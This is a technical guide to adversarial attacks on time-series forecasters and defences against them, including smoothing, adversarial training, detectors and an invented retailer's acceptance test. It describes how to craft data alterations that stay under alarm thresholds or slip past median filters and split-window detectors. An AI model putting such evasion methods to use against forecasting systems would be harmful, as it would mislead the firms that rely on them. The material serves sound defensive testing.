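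The same study's model-free attacks multiply the whole window by a single factor. They caused at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with small steps. If the forecast rises in proportion to the data, the attacker can choose a factor that keeps the forecast's error just below the alarm threshold. For a shop with sales of 100 and an alarm at an error of 15, multiplying every day's sales by 1.14 raises the thirty-day forecast to 114. The formula for the factor uses the true future value, which a real attacker would have to guess.

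On the three datasets in the table, these attacks caused between 40% and 277% more error than the gradient attack, mainly because the gradient attack was weak. On river flow, the error under the gradient attack was 8.89, lower than the ordinary error of 10.62. In the electricity test, the smallest steps were 0.00001 long, so a thousand of them could change the window by at most 0.01.

Anand and Pappas also show that developers can check, before any attack, whether a state-space model's summary of the past grows or shrinks over time. If it grows by 6% an hour, a false reading from 84 hours ago has more than 130 times its original effect, but if it shrinks by 10% an hour, the effect is practically zero. In a simplified linear model whose growth factors were close to or above 1, the error under attack rose as the window or the horizon got longer.

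### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works on a forecaster that is already trained. Yoon and colleagues applied it in 2022 to DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts by drawing possible futures. They added random noise to every value in the window, drew one future, and repeated this with fresh noise until they had 100. Together, these futures form the smoothed forecast.

Smoothing helps most where a forecaster reacts sharply to a small change. The earlier forecast jumps from 100 to 110 when yesterday's sales pass 101, so changing that day's figure from 100 to 102 raises the forecast by 10. If the shop adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the figure and averages the resulting forecasts, the same change raises the forecast only from 104.2 to 105.8. But smoothing also changes the forecast for unaltered data, from 100 to 104.2.

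Smoothing does not help a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out and the central forecast stays the same. The attack on the thirty-day forecaster still raises its forecast from 100 to 106. The noise also widens the range of possible futures. Yoon and colleagues often used noise with a standard deviation of half of each value. For sales of 100 a day, this would increase the thirty-day forecast's standard deviation from 20 to about 34, and the shop in the fresh-stock example would order 114.6 units instead of 108.6. Smoothing would therefore add 6 units to the order every day, as much as an attack that raised the forecast by 6.

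Yoon and colleagues combined smoothing with noisy training, which adds smaller random changes to the training data. The table shows their results on M4-Daily, a collection of daily time series, as total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values. They measured the budget as Dang-Nhu and colleagues did for share prices, so with a 56-day window, a budget of 1.0 allows each day's value to change by about 13%.

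| Defence | Day 1, no attack | Day 1, budget 1.0 | Day 14, no attack | Day 14, budget 1.0 | Day 14, budget 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.398 | 0.062 | 0.376 | 0.442 |
| Smoothing | 0.026 | 0.369 | 0.065 | 0.327 | 0.392 |
| Noisy training | 0.027 | 0.247 | 0.056 | 0.219 | 0.493 |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.236 | 0.055 | 0.194 | 0.415 |

Most of the protection came from noisy training, and smoothing added a little. Even with both, an attack raised the first-day error from 0.028 to 0.236. At the largest attack budget, noisy training alone gave worse forecasts for day 14 than no defence. In the electricity tests, which used less noise, smoothing made almost no difference. These results are dated because they cover one recurrent network and none of the pretrained forecasters that firms have since adopted.

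### What the guarantee covers

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training lacks. Yoon and colleagues prove that the quantiles of the smoothed forecast move, on average, by at most a constant times the L2 norm of an attacker's change to the data. The guarantee covers only stability, so a forecaster that is always wrong by the same amount satisfies it. It also limits only the average movement across all quantiles. If that average is 1 unit, the top tenth of the quantiles could have moved by 10 units while the rest stayed still, and a shop that orders from a high quantile would get little protection. In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues measure errors under attack but don't report the guaranteed limit.

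A newer result gives a limit that a tester can calculate. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, study models that output a single number. The tester runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and estimates the variance C of the outputs and the length G of the smoothed model's gradient. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and R is the L2 norm of the attacker's change, the smoothed output moves by at most

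√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G.

For the thirty-day forecaster with noise of 5 units, C is 7.5 and G is about 0.55. Changing every day by 2 units has an L2 norm of about 11. The first term is zero because C equals σ²G² for any linear model, so the limit is 11 × 0.55, or 6 units, and the attack reaches it exactly. A version of the formula that uses only the variance, without the gradient, gives a much looser limit of 30 units.

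The formula is less exact for deep networks. Zhang and Frank tested it on a network that estimates the rotation angle of a digit in an image. For most images, an attack had to be about 3.4 times the guaranteed safe size before it moved the estimate by more than 10 degrees. In 2 cases out of 100, an attack within the guaranteed safe size succeeded, because the tester can only estimate the variance and gradient from samples. The method is reliable with about 10,000 samples or more, but strictly valid only as the number of samples grows without limit.

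Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input, and can certify a limit on how far a small alteration could move the output. A 14-day forecast would need a limit for each day, and a firm that makes a million forecasts a night could not run 10,000 noisy copies for each one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies slowness as the main weakness of smoothing for classifiers. Smoothing without certifying a limit takes less computation for a forecaster like DeepAR, which already draws 100 possible futures and can add new noise to the input before each one. Other certified methods for time series cover different tasks, such as anomaly detection, the subject of *Fortifying Time Series* (2026).

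### False data in related series

Some forecasters predict many series together, so that last week's raincoat sales can improve the forecast for umbrellas. An attacker can then change the umbrella forecast by altering only the raincoat records. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this indirect attack on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecast ten series at once. Their data covered electricity use, road traffic, taxi rides and visits to Wikipedia pages.

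The attack is also sparse, meaning it alters only a few of the other series. One version runs projected gradient descent with every series free to change, then keeps the few series with the largest total changes and restores the rest. Another trains a generator that randomly chooses which series to alter and by how much. Both are designed to halve or double the target forecast, and Liu and colleagues report whichever does more harm. They measure error with a quantile loss, which scores the forecast's quantiles from 10% to 90%.

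On electricity data, altering one of the nine other series raised the error by 20% with the first version and 50% with the second. Altering five raised it by 102% and 214%. The generator meets the limit on the number of altered series only on average, so it sometimes alters too many, which may explain part of its advantage. An attack computed on a single-series forecaster harmed DeepVAR only a third as much as one computed on DeepVAR itself.

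These attacks could make large changes, up to half the largest value in the window for each value. If a shop's best day in that window was 120 units, the attacker could change any day's figure by up to 60. The study doesn't test random changes of that size. It does show that protecting only the records of the series being forecast leaves the forecaster open to attack through other inputs.

Liu and colleagues compared two defences, smoothing and what they call a mini-max defence, with noisy training alone. The mini-max defence is adversarial training that alternates between training the generator to harm the forecaster and training the forecaster on the altered data. The table shows the quantile loss when the generator attack altered five series.

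| Defence | Electricity, no attack | Electricity, attacked | Wikipedia, no attack | Wikipedia, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0.914 | 0.175 | 0.534 |
| Noisy training | 0.237 | 0.842 | 0.084 | 0.276 |
| Noisy training and smoothing | 0.224 | 0.928 | 0.083 | 0.171 |
| Mini-max | 0.234 | 0.527 | 0.238 | 0.130 |

The mini-max defence did best here, but other results from the study are less favourable. When the generator altered only one electricity series, all three defences did worse (0.494 to 0.594) than no defence (0.436). When the first version of the attack altered five series, the mini-max model's central forecasts missed by 96% on average, compared with 75% for the undefended model, although the mini-max model had a slightly lower quantile loss. A shop that ordered stock to match the central forecast would have been worse off with the defence. The results also varied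 so much that many of the differences could be due to chance.

On Wikipedia data, the mini-max defence raised the error by 36% when there was no attack. The attack then lowered the error from 0.238 to 0.130. The attack may have failed to find the most harmful change to the input, so 0.130 is poor evidence of robustness.

The study's guarantee for smoothing is also too weak to use. Under it, the probability of staying below any given level changes by at most (√d/σ)·‖δ‖, where d is the number of series, σ is the noise level, and ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the change to the input. With ten series and the study's σ of 0.1, changing all 96 values of one series by 5% gives a limit of about 15. A probability can't change by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out.

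### Simpler measures

A firm can also limit the damage from altered inputs without training the forecaster to resist them. The studies discussed here contain little direct evidence on such measures, but simple arithmetic shows when they should help.

**Dropping untrusted inputs.** Suppose an umbrella forecast gives a weight of 0.05 to each of the last 30 days of raincoat sales. Raising each of those figures by 2 units raises the forecast by 3. Removing raincoat sales from the model prevents this, but can make the forecast less accurate. To measure the lost accuracy, the firm retrains without that input and compares the two models' errors on past data. The loss may be too large for some inputs, such as temperature in a forecast of electricity demand.

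**Robust scaling.** Many networks divide the input window by its average and multiply the output by the same number. If sales are 100 units a day for thirty days and someone records one day as 400, the average rises to 110 while the median stays at 100. Scaling by the median therefore protects against a few large false values, but not against many small ones, since adding 2 units to every day raises both the average and the median to 102.

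**Ensembles.** Averaging the two similar thirty-day forecasters reduced the worst movement only from 6 to 4.8, because the same false data shifted both. Forecasters that use different sources offer more protection. Suppose three of them predict 98, 100 and 103, and a false promotion raises the second prediction to 160. The average rises to about 120, but the median only moves from 100 to 103. However, each forecaster lacks the data the other two use, so each is probably less accurate.

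An equal blend of the thirty-day forecaster and the plain average moves by at most 3.3 units when the attacker changes each day's value by 2, compared with 6 for the original forecaster, but it follows trends less closely. There was a similar tradeoff with the grid battery described earlier, which lost less under attack when it used a simpler, linear price forecaster but also earned less without an attack.

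### The price of a less accurate forecast

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose training cuts the shift an attacker can cause in the fresh-stock example from 20 units to 10, but makes forecasts slightly less accurate, raising the standard deviation of demand around the forecast from 20 to 21. The table gives the shop's average daily cost.

| | Ordinary forecaster | Robust forecaster |
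|---|---|---|
| No attack | $43.6 | $45.8 |
| Attack that lowers the forecast | $66.8 | $51.3 |

The robust forecaster costs $2.2 more than the ordinary one on a normal day and saves $15.5 on a day with an attack. It saves money overall if attacks occur on more than 2.2/(2.2 + 15.5) of days, which is about 12%, or one day in eight. For a shop that expects three attacks a year, the ordinary forecaster would cost less.

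The firm should weight each day by the money at stake. An attack on a holiday order twenty times the usual size counts as twenty attacked days, and a careful attacker would choose that order. Nobody knows how often attacks occur, but the firm can calculate the share of attacked days at which the robust forecaster breaks even and judge whether attacks that frequent are plausible. It can also use the robust forecaster only for items whose data outsiders can alter.

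The same formula applies to forecast errors. The next table uses Yoon and colleagues' results for the first forecast step, with a budget of 1.0.

| Dataset and defence | Extra error, no attack | Error saved under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4-Daily, smoothing | 0.008 | 0.029 | 22% |
| M4-Daily, noisy training | 0.009 | 0.151 | 6% |
| M4-Daily, both | 0.010 | 0.162 | 6% |
| Traffic, noisy training | 0.003 | 0.013 | 19% |
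| Traffic, both | 0.040 | 0.041 | 49% |

On traffic data, using both defences is worthwhile only if at least about half of all forecasts are under attack. The defences also help less against smaller attacks. On M4-Daily, reducing the attack budget to 0.2 raises the break-even share for both defences together from 6% to 20%.

Noisy training can also make a forecaster more accurate on unaltered inputs. It lowered DeepAR's error over the whole forecast on all three datasets for which Yoon and colleagues report that figure, for example from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity. Such a defence is useful even without any attacks, though ordinary regularisation might improve accuracy as much. The firm should also check accuracy separately for promotions and holidays, because a forecaster trained to respond less to sudden jumps will probably react too slowly to real ones.

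### Attacking the defence

A defence can look effective just because it blocks the one attack used to test it. Suppose the shop replaces each day's sales with the median of that day and its two neighbours. This removes a false spike on a single day, whatever its size, so a tester who tries only such spikes would see every attack fail. But suppose the thirty-day forecaster's negative weights are on the ten oldest days. The original attack then changes the recorded sales to 98 for ten days and 102 for the next twenty. The median filter leaves this pattern unchanged, and the forecast still rises to 106.

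Tests on real forecasters can be falsely reassuring in the same way. Su and colleagues found that projected gradient descent, a standard attack, lowered SegRNN's error on traffic data from 0.694 to 0.688, while their own attack raised it to 0.722. Someone who ran only the standard attack might have concluded that SegRNN needed no defence.

The tester should therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence, and include it in the attack:

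- Against adversarial training, use more steps, more starting points and other kinds of change than the developer used. The mini-max defence, for example, trained against the same kind of generator that later attacked it.
- Against smoothing, average the slopes over many noisy copies before each step, because the slope from one copy is mostly noise.
- Against an ensemble, attack the final combined forecast. Against a median of three, this means looking for changes that mislead two of the forecasters.
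- Against filters, rounding or binning, where slopes may be zero, run a random search on the whole system.
- After dropping an input, check whether the same outsider can still alter one of the remaining inputs.

Another useful check is to remove the budget, so that the attack can change the data by any amount. Almost any useful forecaster will give a very different forecast if its whole history changes. If the attack still can't move the forecast, the attack is probably broken, and the tester should fix it before concluding that the defence works.

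## Detecting and repairing altered data in use

Training can make a forecaster less sensitive to false data, but to detect alterations, a firm has to check new data before using it in a forecast. Some checks are exact, such as verifying a file's digital signature, and rarely raise false alarms. Judging whether an unusual figure is false is much harder, because real demand is sometimes unusual too.

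### Four checks before the forecast

It makes sense to run the exact checks first and leave the statistical one until last.

| Check | Attacks it stops | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the signature valid, and do old figures match the stored copy? | An intruder alters a feed or rewrites past records | A supplier signs a false promotion; someone heats a sensor |
| 2. Does a second source agree? | One sensor, price feed or news report is false | False data reaches both sources; a rival makes real purchases |
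| 3. Are the figures possible, and do they match stock and takings? | Someone invents sales of goods the shop never had | Someone moves sales from one day to another |
| 4. Are the figures close to what a model expects? | Large or sudden changes | Small or gradual changes |

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend cryptographic hashes and digital signatures for detecting altered data. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The agencies advise having anyone who revises the data sign the new version, and recording every change in a permanent log.

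Su and colleagues point out that many published attacks alter each input window independently. Comparing new data with stored copies blocks these attacks and takes little computation. For the thirty-day forecaster, tonight's window and last night's should share 29 figures, apart from signed corrections. An attacker can therefore give each figure only one false value, which limits the attack to the sustained rise of 2 units calculated earlier.

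A missing reading should count as a failed check. Otherwise an attacker who can't forge a signature could block the message and let the gap-filling rule distort the forecast.

The fourth check is weak against small changes. Suppose the shop's model predicts daily sales with a typical error of 5 units, and the shop divides each day's squared error by 25 and adds up the results over thirty days. The total averages 30 on clean data and varies by about 8. Changing every figure by 2 units raises the average only to 34.8, which is too small a rise to stand out from the normal variation.

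A check based on the forecaster's weights does better. The shop adds the errors on days with positive weights and subtracts those on days with negative weights. The attack raises this sum by 60, compared with a normal spread of about 27. An alarm set at 60 would catch half of these attacks and give false alarms on about 1.4% of clean windows.

Attackers can also design their attacks to avoid setting off an alarm, as the supermarket insider did. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* addresses this by training the forecaster on attacks that stay just below the alarm's threshold.

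### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a plug-in that detects attacks by using pretrained forecasters' ability to accept inputs of different lengths. In one version, the plug-in splits 480 hours of data into odd and even hours, makes a forecast from each half, and raises an alarm if the correlation between the two forecasts is below a threshold. The idea is that changes designed for the full window will affect the two halves differently. The plug-in needs no examples of attacks because the threshold is based on clean data alone.

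Ma and colleagues tested the detector with TimeGPT, TimeLLM and TimesFM on three electricity datasets, mostly against the query attack that Liu and colleagues had used on TimeGPT. Depending on the model, dataset and input length, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of clean windows. It missed at most 1% of gradient attacks on TimesFM.

Each test had only about 66 to 134 clean windows, too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. In one test, 82 windows produced no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The thresholds' nominal false-alarm rates are also lower than the rates to expect on new data. In another test, the threshold was the second-lowest correlation among 66 clean windows, for a nominal rate of 1.5%. But a new clean window has a 2 in 67 chance of falling below that value, so the expected rate is 3%.

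Ma and colleagues also show that catching more attacks can mean more false alarms. For TimesFM on one dataset, raising the nominal false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% cut missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but increased actual false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

The plug-in may work less well for a shop. It compares two forecasts by their correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall together but ignores their level. If false data raises one forecast by 6 units every day and the other by 2, the correlation stays the same. Measuring the distance between the forecasts would reveal the difference, and doing so cut missed attacks from 6.8% to 1.0% in one comparison. The two forecasts also cover alternate time steps. An offset of one hour hardly matters for electricity, but with daily sales the plug-in would compare a Friday with a Saturday.

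The study does not test an attack designed to evade the plug-in. Its "adaptive" attack alters only 40% of the time steps, and the plug-in missed 1.0% of these attacks. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can't predict which shortened inputs the firm will choose. However, an attacker could look for changes that shift most of the possible forecasts in the same way. Recording 98 for ten days and 102 for the next twenty is one such change, because the pattern remains when every second day is removed.

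### Finding attacks hidden from a physical model

Operators of power grids and factories often check sensors with a physical model, which uses the plant's equations to predict each reading. An attacker who knows the equations can keep the false readings close enough to the predictions to avoid an alarm. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, add a second detector, which uses TimesFM to predict the next readings from past ones. It computes

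g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of differences between the readings and the predictions, and Σ is the covariance of those differences on clean data. For one sensor, g is the squared error measured in standard deviations. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

They simulated a weight on a spring, with three sensors, and a small power grid with 34 measurements. On the grid, the TimesFM detector found the hidden attack in all ten trials, while the physical model raised no alarms. On the spring, the TimesFM detector's false-alarm rate was 0.5%, compared with 2.8% for the physical model. They also tested both detectors against a replay attack, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back. On the spring, the TimesFM detector raised alarms continuously from 20 steps after the replay began, while the physical model raised them for only three steps.

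In the main tests, the attacker didn't know about the TimesFM detector. In a smaller test, with one sensor and ten trials, the attacker could query the detector and try to avoid both alarms, and the attack had only 1/91 of its original effect. But the attacker's search was short. An attacker who used gradients might do much better, because TimesFM's weights are public and an earlier release was by far the most sensitive to gradient attacks in the six-model study.

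Sales are also far less predictable than a spring, whose measurement noise was about 1% of its movement. This kind of detector can find only changes that stand out from the forecaster's ordinary errors.

### Detecting, repairing and auditing energy data

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines three tools for electricity suppliers. The detector has six small models that each score a different kind of evidence, such as how well the forecaster predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part. A seventh model combines the scores and accepts or rejects the window. Reinforcement learning trains all seven together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

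The best version caught 96.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean windows. An ordinary network given the same kinds of evidence caught 94.8% and raised false alarms on 3.4%, so reinforcement learning improved the results only slightly.

Detection performance depended on the forecaster. Shi and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The best version scored between 0.92 and 1.00 with TimeLLM, but on two of the three datasets it scored only about 0.78 with TimesFM under the query attack. Half the test windows were attacked, so rejecting every window would have scored 0.67.

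The attacks were probably easy to spot. In one regional dataset, the average squared change was 2.4 times the variance of the clean data, equivalent to moving every value by about 1.6 standard deviations. A few nearly flat windows could have inflated this average. The detector was also trained on examples of the same two attack methods used to test it. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. But neither attack used that knowledge, so the defence is untested against an attacker who adapts to it.

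When the detector rejects a window, the repair tool separates the data into a slow trend and faster fluctuations, then shrinks the fluctuations. It bases the amount of shrinkage on the most similar clean window in the same customer's history. If none is similar enough, it makes no repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent values will continue.

Repair reduced the squared distance from the clean data by 35% to 83%, but in all six tests the repaired data was still further from the clean data, on average, than a flat line at the window's mean. The forecasts improved by varying amounts. In the regional dataset, for example, repair halved the attack's effect on TimeLLM's forecasts but reduced its effect on TimesFM's by only 10%.

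The tool worked worst when conditions were unusual:

| Conditions | Rejected windows repaired | Reduction in distance from clean data | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the stored history | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

The third tool is a language model that reads device logs and reports suspected attacks to a person, citing specific log entries. In a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alerts in 30 days. Fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised 8 false alerts. The language model found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands, but only two of the four that gradually falsified measurements, the type of attack most relevant to forecasting.

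### Ten attacks among 10,000 forecasts

Suppose a chain makes 10,000 forecasts a day, and an attacker has altered the data for 10 of them. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, close to the best results above, raises 9.5 true alarms on average. It also raises about 200 false alarms (2% of the 9,990 clean forecasts), so only 4.5% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. In the chain's case, perfect detection would add only half a true alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Axelsson thought most operators would have lost faith in a detector even when half its alarms were real. The share can be much lower in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert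 Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

Checking the chain's alarms would take 35 hours of staff time a day at ten minutes each. Staff who find that 21 of every 22 alarms are false will probably stop looking carefully. Automatic blocking avoids this work but stops 21 good forecasts for every altered one. It is worthwhile only if an average attack would cost the chain more than 21 times as much as wrongly blocking a forecast.

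The chain should therefore decide how many alarms it can investigate before it chooses a detector. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares detection methods using simulated attacks on computer systems. Matching events against known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, the same method found none, and the best method found 49%.

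*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A simple version is to act only if the same item raises an alarm two days in a row. This would leave 9 true alarms and 4 false ones if the errors on the two days were independent, but in practice they aren't, because a real rise in demand can cause false alarms on both days. Waiting also gives the attacker an extra day.

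Grouping alarms by data source causes no delay. A supplier with 50 items would normally trigger about one false alarm a day, but it would trigger about ten alarms at once if all ten altered forecasts used its promotion calendar.

### Real changes that look like attacks

Weather agencies also have to decide whether a surprising reading is an error. They compare each reading with a short-range forecast. According to Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, a typical check rejects air pressure readings that differ from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals. Near the centre of a severe storm, the forecast itself can be wrong by more than that. For a storm over France in December 1999, ECMWF, the European weather centre, reports a model pressure of 970 hectopascals and a measured pressure of 963.5. Neighbouring stations supported the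 lower reading, so the model was wrong.

ECMWF gave surprising readings less weight instead of discarding them. Under the Huber norm, a reading's influence grows with its distance from the expected value up to a threshold, then stays constant. Tavolato and Isaksen report in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* that this made it safe to relax the rejection limit from about 5 standard deviations to 15.

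Limiting how much a single record can change a demand estimate reduces the effect of large false values. If a shop expects to sell 100 units with a typical error of 5, a record of 150 might change the estimate only as much as a record of 108 would. If sales really have risen, records from the next few days raise the estimate further until it catches up. Small false changes still have their full effect.

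The speed of a change in the data is a poor guide to its cause. NSA guidance suggests that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but a heatwave can raise demand overnight, and a careful attacker can alter data slowly. Independent evidence is more useful, because a real rise in sales also appears in card payments, stock counts and often sales at other stores. These checks would still miss a rival who buys products to distort the forecast, because those sales are real.

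Some detectors can't adjust to a permanent change on their own. Anand and colleagues' detector adds readings to its memory only when there is no alarm, which keeps false data out. If a shop's sales rose permanently from 100 to 150, a detector with this rule would leave the new figures out of its memory, keep comparing sales with 100, and raise an alarm every day until someone reset it.

### Choosing a response

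Suppose the forecast for the fresh-stock shop jumps from 100 to 140 and the detector raises an alarm. Either the data is false and demand will still average 100, or the rise is real and demand will average 140. The table shows the shop's average cost for the day at the same prices as before.

| Response | Order | Cost if the data is false | Cost if the rise is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new forecast | 148.6 | $97.5 | $43.6 |
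| Hold the last forecast | 108.6 | $43.6 | $128.5 |
| Raise the order by at most 20 | 128.6 | $61.3 | $66.8 |

The best response depends on how likely the data is to be false. Using the new forecast is cheapest if that probability is below 39%, capping the order is cheapest from 39% to 78%, and keeping the previous forecast is cheapest above 78%. If the only evidence is an alarm from the detector in the base-rate example, the probability is about 4.5%, so the shop should use the new forecast. If card payments show no matching rise in sales, the probability is much higher and the shop should keep the previous forecast.

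Having a person check an alarm is worthwhile only for large orders. At a probability of 4.5%, knowing the truth would save the shop an average of $2.4, while ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour costs $5. For an order twenty times as large, the saving would be about $49. Staff should therefore start with the alarms that have the most money at stake, and they need evidence the forecaster didn't use, such as a phone call to the supplier about the promotion.

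Each automatic response also has its own weakness:

- Holding the last forecast fails if the attack began earlier. For a shop with a weekly pattern, last Saturday's forecast is a better substitute for this Saturday's than Friday's is.
- A simple model, such as a 30-day average, keeps adjusting to new sales but reacts slowly to a real jump. It should use only data that has passed the first three checks. A persistence forecast can simply repeat a false value if the latest reading is altered.
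- A cap on daily changes lets a patient attacker raise the order by 20 units every day. Measuring the cap from a trusted baseline, such as the simple model's order, prevents this.

An attacker may set off the alarm on purpose. A rival who knows that the shop keeps using its last forecast after an alarm could add an obviously false figure just before a busy weekend, leaving the shop short of stock. The shop should also keep the original data alongside any repaired version, so that it can restore the original figures if the change turns out to be real.

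## Deciding whether the forecaster may be relied on

After testing a forecaster, a firm can use it freely, use it within limits, or keep its existing model. The choice is less arbitrary if the firm sets its pass marks before seeing the results.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Write the threat model. List who can alter each input and what they would gain, then set the largest loss the firm will accept from one day of attack.
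2. Attack the forecaster at three or more budgets, such as the size of a normal correction, the most that the firm's data checks let through, and no limit at all. If a larger budget does less harm, the search has failed, so repeat it with another method.
3. Make random changes of the same sizes, and attack a simple model within the same budgets.
4. Fill in a transfer table. Include a surrogate trained on data an outsider could get, and any model the firm would switch to in an emergency.
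5. Run the altered forecasts through the firm's ordering rule to find the decision loss.
6. Repeat the attacks with the defences on, assuming that the attacker knows about them.
7. Limit what the forecaster can do without a person's approval.
8. Compare the expected cost of each option at several attack frequencies, since nobody knows the true one. Then reject the forecaster, accept it with limits, or accept it outright, and write down which changes would require a new test.

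New releases and new data sources should both be on that last list.

### An invented retailer

Alder Foods is an invented chain of 50 shops, and its figures are also invented. It wants to use a deep network to order a chilled meal that its shops can't keep overnight. The network uses sales records and a promotion calendar that suppliers can edit. Alder's current model averages sales from the same weekday in each of the last four weeks and ignores promotions.

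Each shop normally sells 100 meals a day, or 150 during a promotion. As in the fresh-stock example, a missing meal costs $4 and a surplus meal costs $2. The network's forecasts have a standard error of 20 meals, compared with 24 for the simple model on days without a promotion. Alder decides in advance that no day of attack may cost it more than $2,000.

The two attackers in the threat model are a shop manager who wants more stock and a supplier who wants bigger orders. Both want a higher forecast, so the tester looks for the changes that raise it most. The table shows the results in units, with the decision loss per shop in the last column.

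| Change to the data | Random changes | Attack made on a surrogate | Direct attack | Simple model's worst case | Daily loss, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales altered by up to 1 unit a day | ±1 | +2 | +4 | +1 | $0.8 |
| Sales altered by up to 5 units a day | ±4 | +10 | +17 | +5 | $13.3 |
| One false promotion | – | +50 | +50 | 0 | $73.7 |

The manager's attack is more sophisticated, but it affects a single shop and costs Alder at most $13.3 a day. The supplier doesn't need a surrogate or a gradient, because anyone can guess that a promotion raises the forecast. A false promotion affects all 50 shops and costs about $3,700, so the network fails Alder's test.

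Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem. In Alder's tests, it reduces the effect of the manager's best attack from 17 units to 11, but a false promotion still adds 50, as it should in any forecaster that responds properly to promotions. Alder leaves adversarial training out because it also raises the standard error from 20 to 20.5, and would be worthwhile only if managers falsified records on about one shop-day in seven or more.

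It then considers a cap that stops any automatic order from exceeding the usual 108.6 units by more than 30. The next table compares the three options over a year with 30 days of real promotions. The first three columns give the average daily cost per shop, and the last three give the yearly cost for the whole chain.

| Option | Normal day | Real promotion | False promotion | No attacks | 3 days of attack | 30 days of attack |
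|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | $43.6 | $43.6 | $117.3 | $796,000 | $807,000 | $907,000 |
| Deploy with the cap | $43.6 | $66.8 | $78.5 | $831,000 | $836,000 | $883,000 |
| Keep the simple model | $52.4 | $161.6 | $52.4 | $1,119,000 | $1,119,000 | $1,119,000 |

False promotions don't mislead the simple model because it doesn't respond to promotions, but missing the real ones makes it the most expensive option unless there are more than about 88 days of attack a year. Deploying the forecaster without a cap is cheapest with fewer than about 18 days of attack a year. Only the cap keeps the loss from one attack below $2,000, at about $1,740.

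The cap is expensive because it also blocks orders for real promotions. Alder can avoid most of that cost by letting a buyer lift the cap after confirming with Alder's own marketing team that the promotion is scheduled. The supplier's confirmation would not be enough, because the supplier is the suspected attacker. Each check takes ten minutes of staff time and costs $5, so 30 checks cost $150 a year, compared with about $35,000 for a cap that nobody can lift. If the check works, the yearly cost stays close to $796,000 however many false promotions suppliers enter.

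Alder therefore accepts the network with a cap that a buyer can lift. The attacks it found give only a lower limit on the harm, so Alder also checks how wrong the results would have to be to change the decision. Even if each false promotion did ten times the measured damage under the plain cap, three a year would cost about $52,000, and the simple model would still cost about $236,000 a year more than the capped network.

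### Measuring more than accuracy

Two December 2025 studies of credit-risk models use some of the same measures. Both concern classifiers, which estimate whether a borrower will default, so their percentages don't apply to sales forecasts. The measures they chose are still relevant, as are the mistakes that are easy to make with them.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network trained on credit-default data. The attack took ten gradient steps and could change each input by up to 0.05 standard deviations.

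| Measure | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a defaulter above a non-defaulter (AUROC) | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 53,814 | 54,192 |

Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, nearly doubled, while expected loss rose by 5% and tail loss by only 0.7%.

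The 5% measures how far the bank's estimate of its losses moved, not how much money it lost, because the attack changes the predictions but not the borrowers. Baviskar computes expected loss by multiplying each predicted probability of default by the amount owed and the share of the loan that the lender would lose. The estimate probably rose because most borrowers repay, and the attack makes good borrowers look risky and bad ones look safe. A real applicant would only want to look safer. To find the decision loss, a tester would have to work out which loans the bank would make using the changed predictions and what those borrowers actually repaid.

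Adversarial training raised the AUROC to about 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 with one. The attack still lowered the AUROC by about 0.077, as much as it did before the training. But the calibration error under attack fell from 0.081 to about 0.03, so a tester who looked only at ranking would have missed the main benefit. The equivalent test for a forecaster is to count how often actual sales fall below its 10% and 90% quantiles, with and without an attack.

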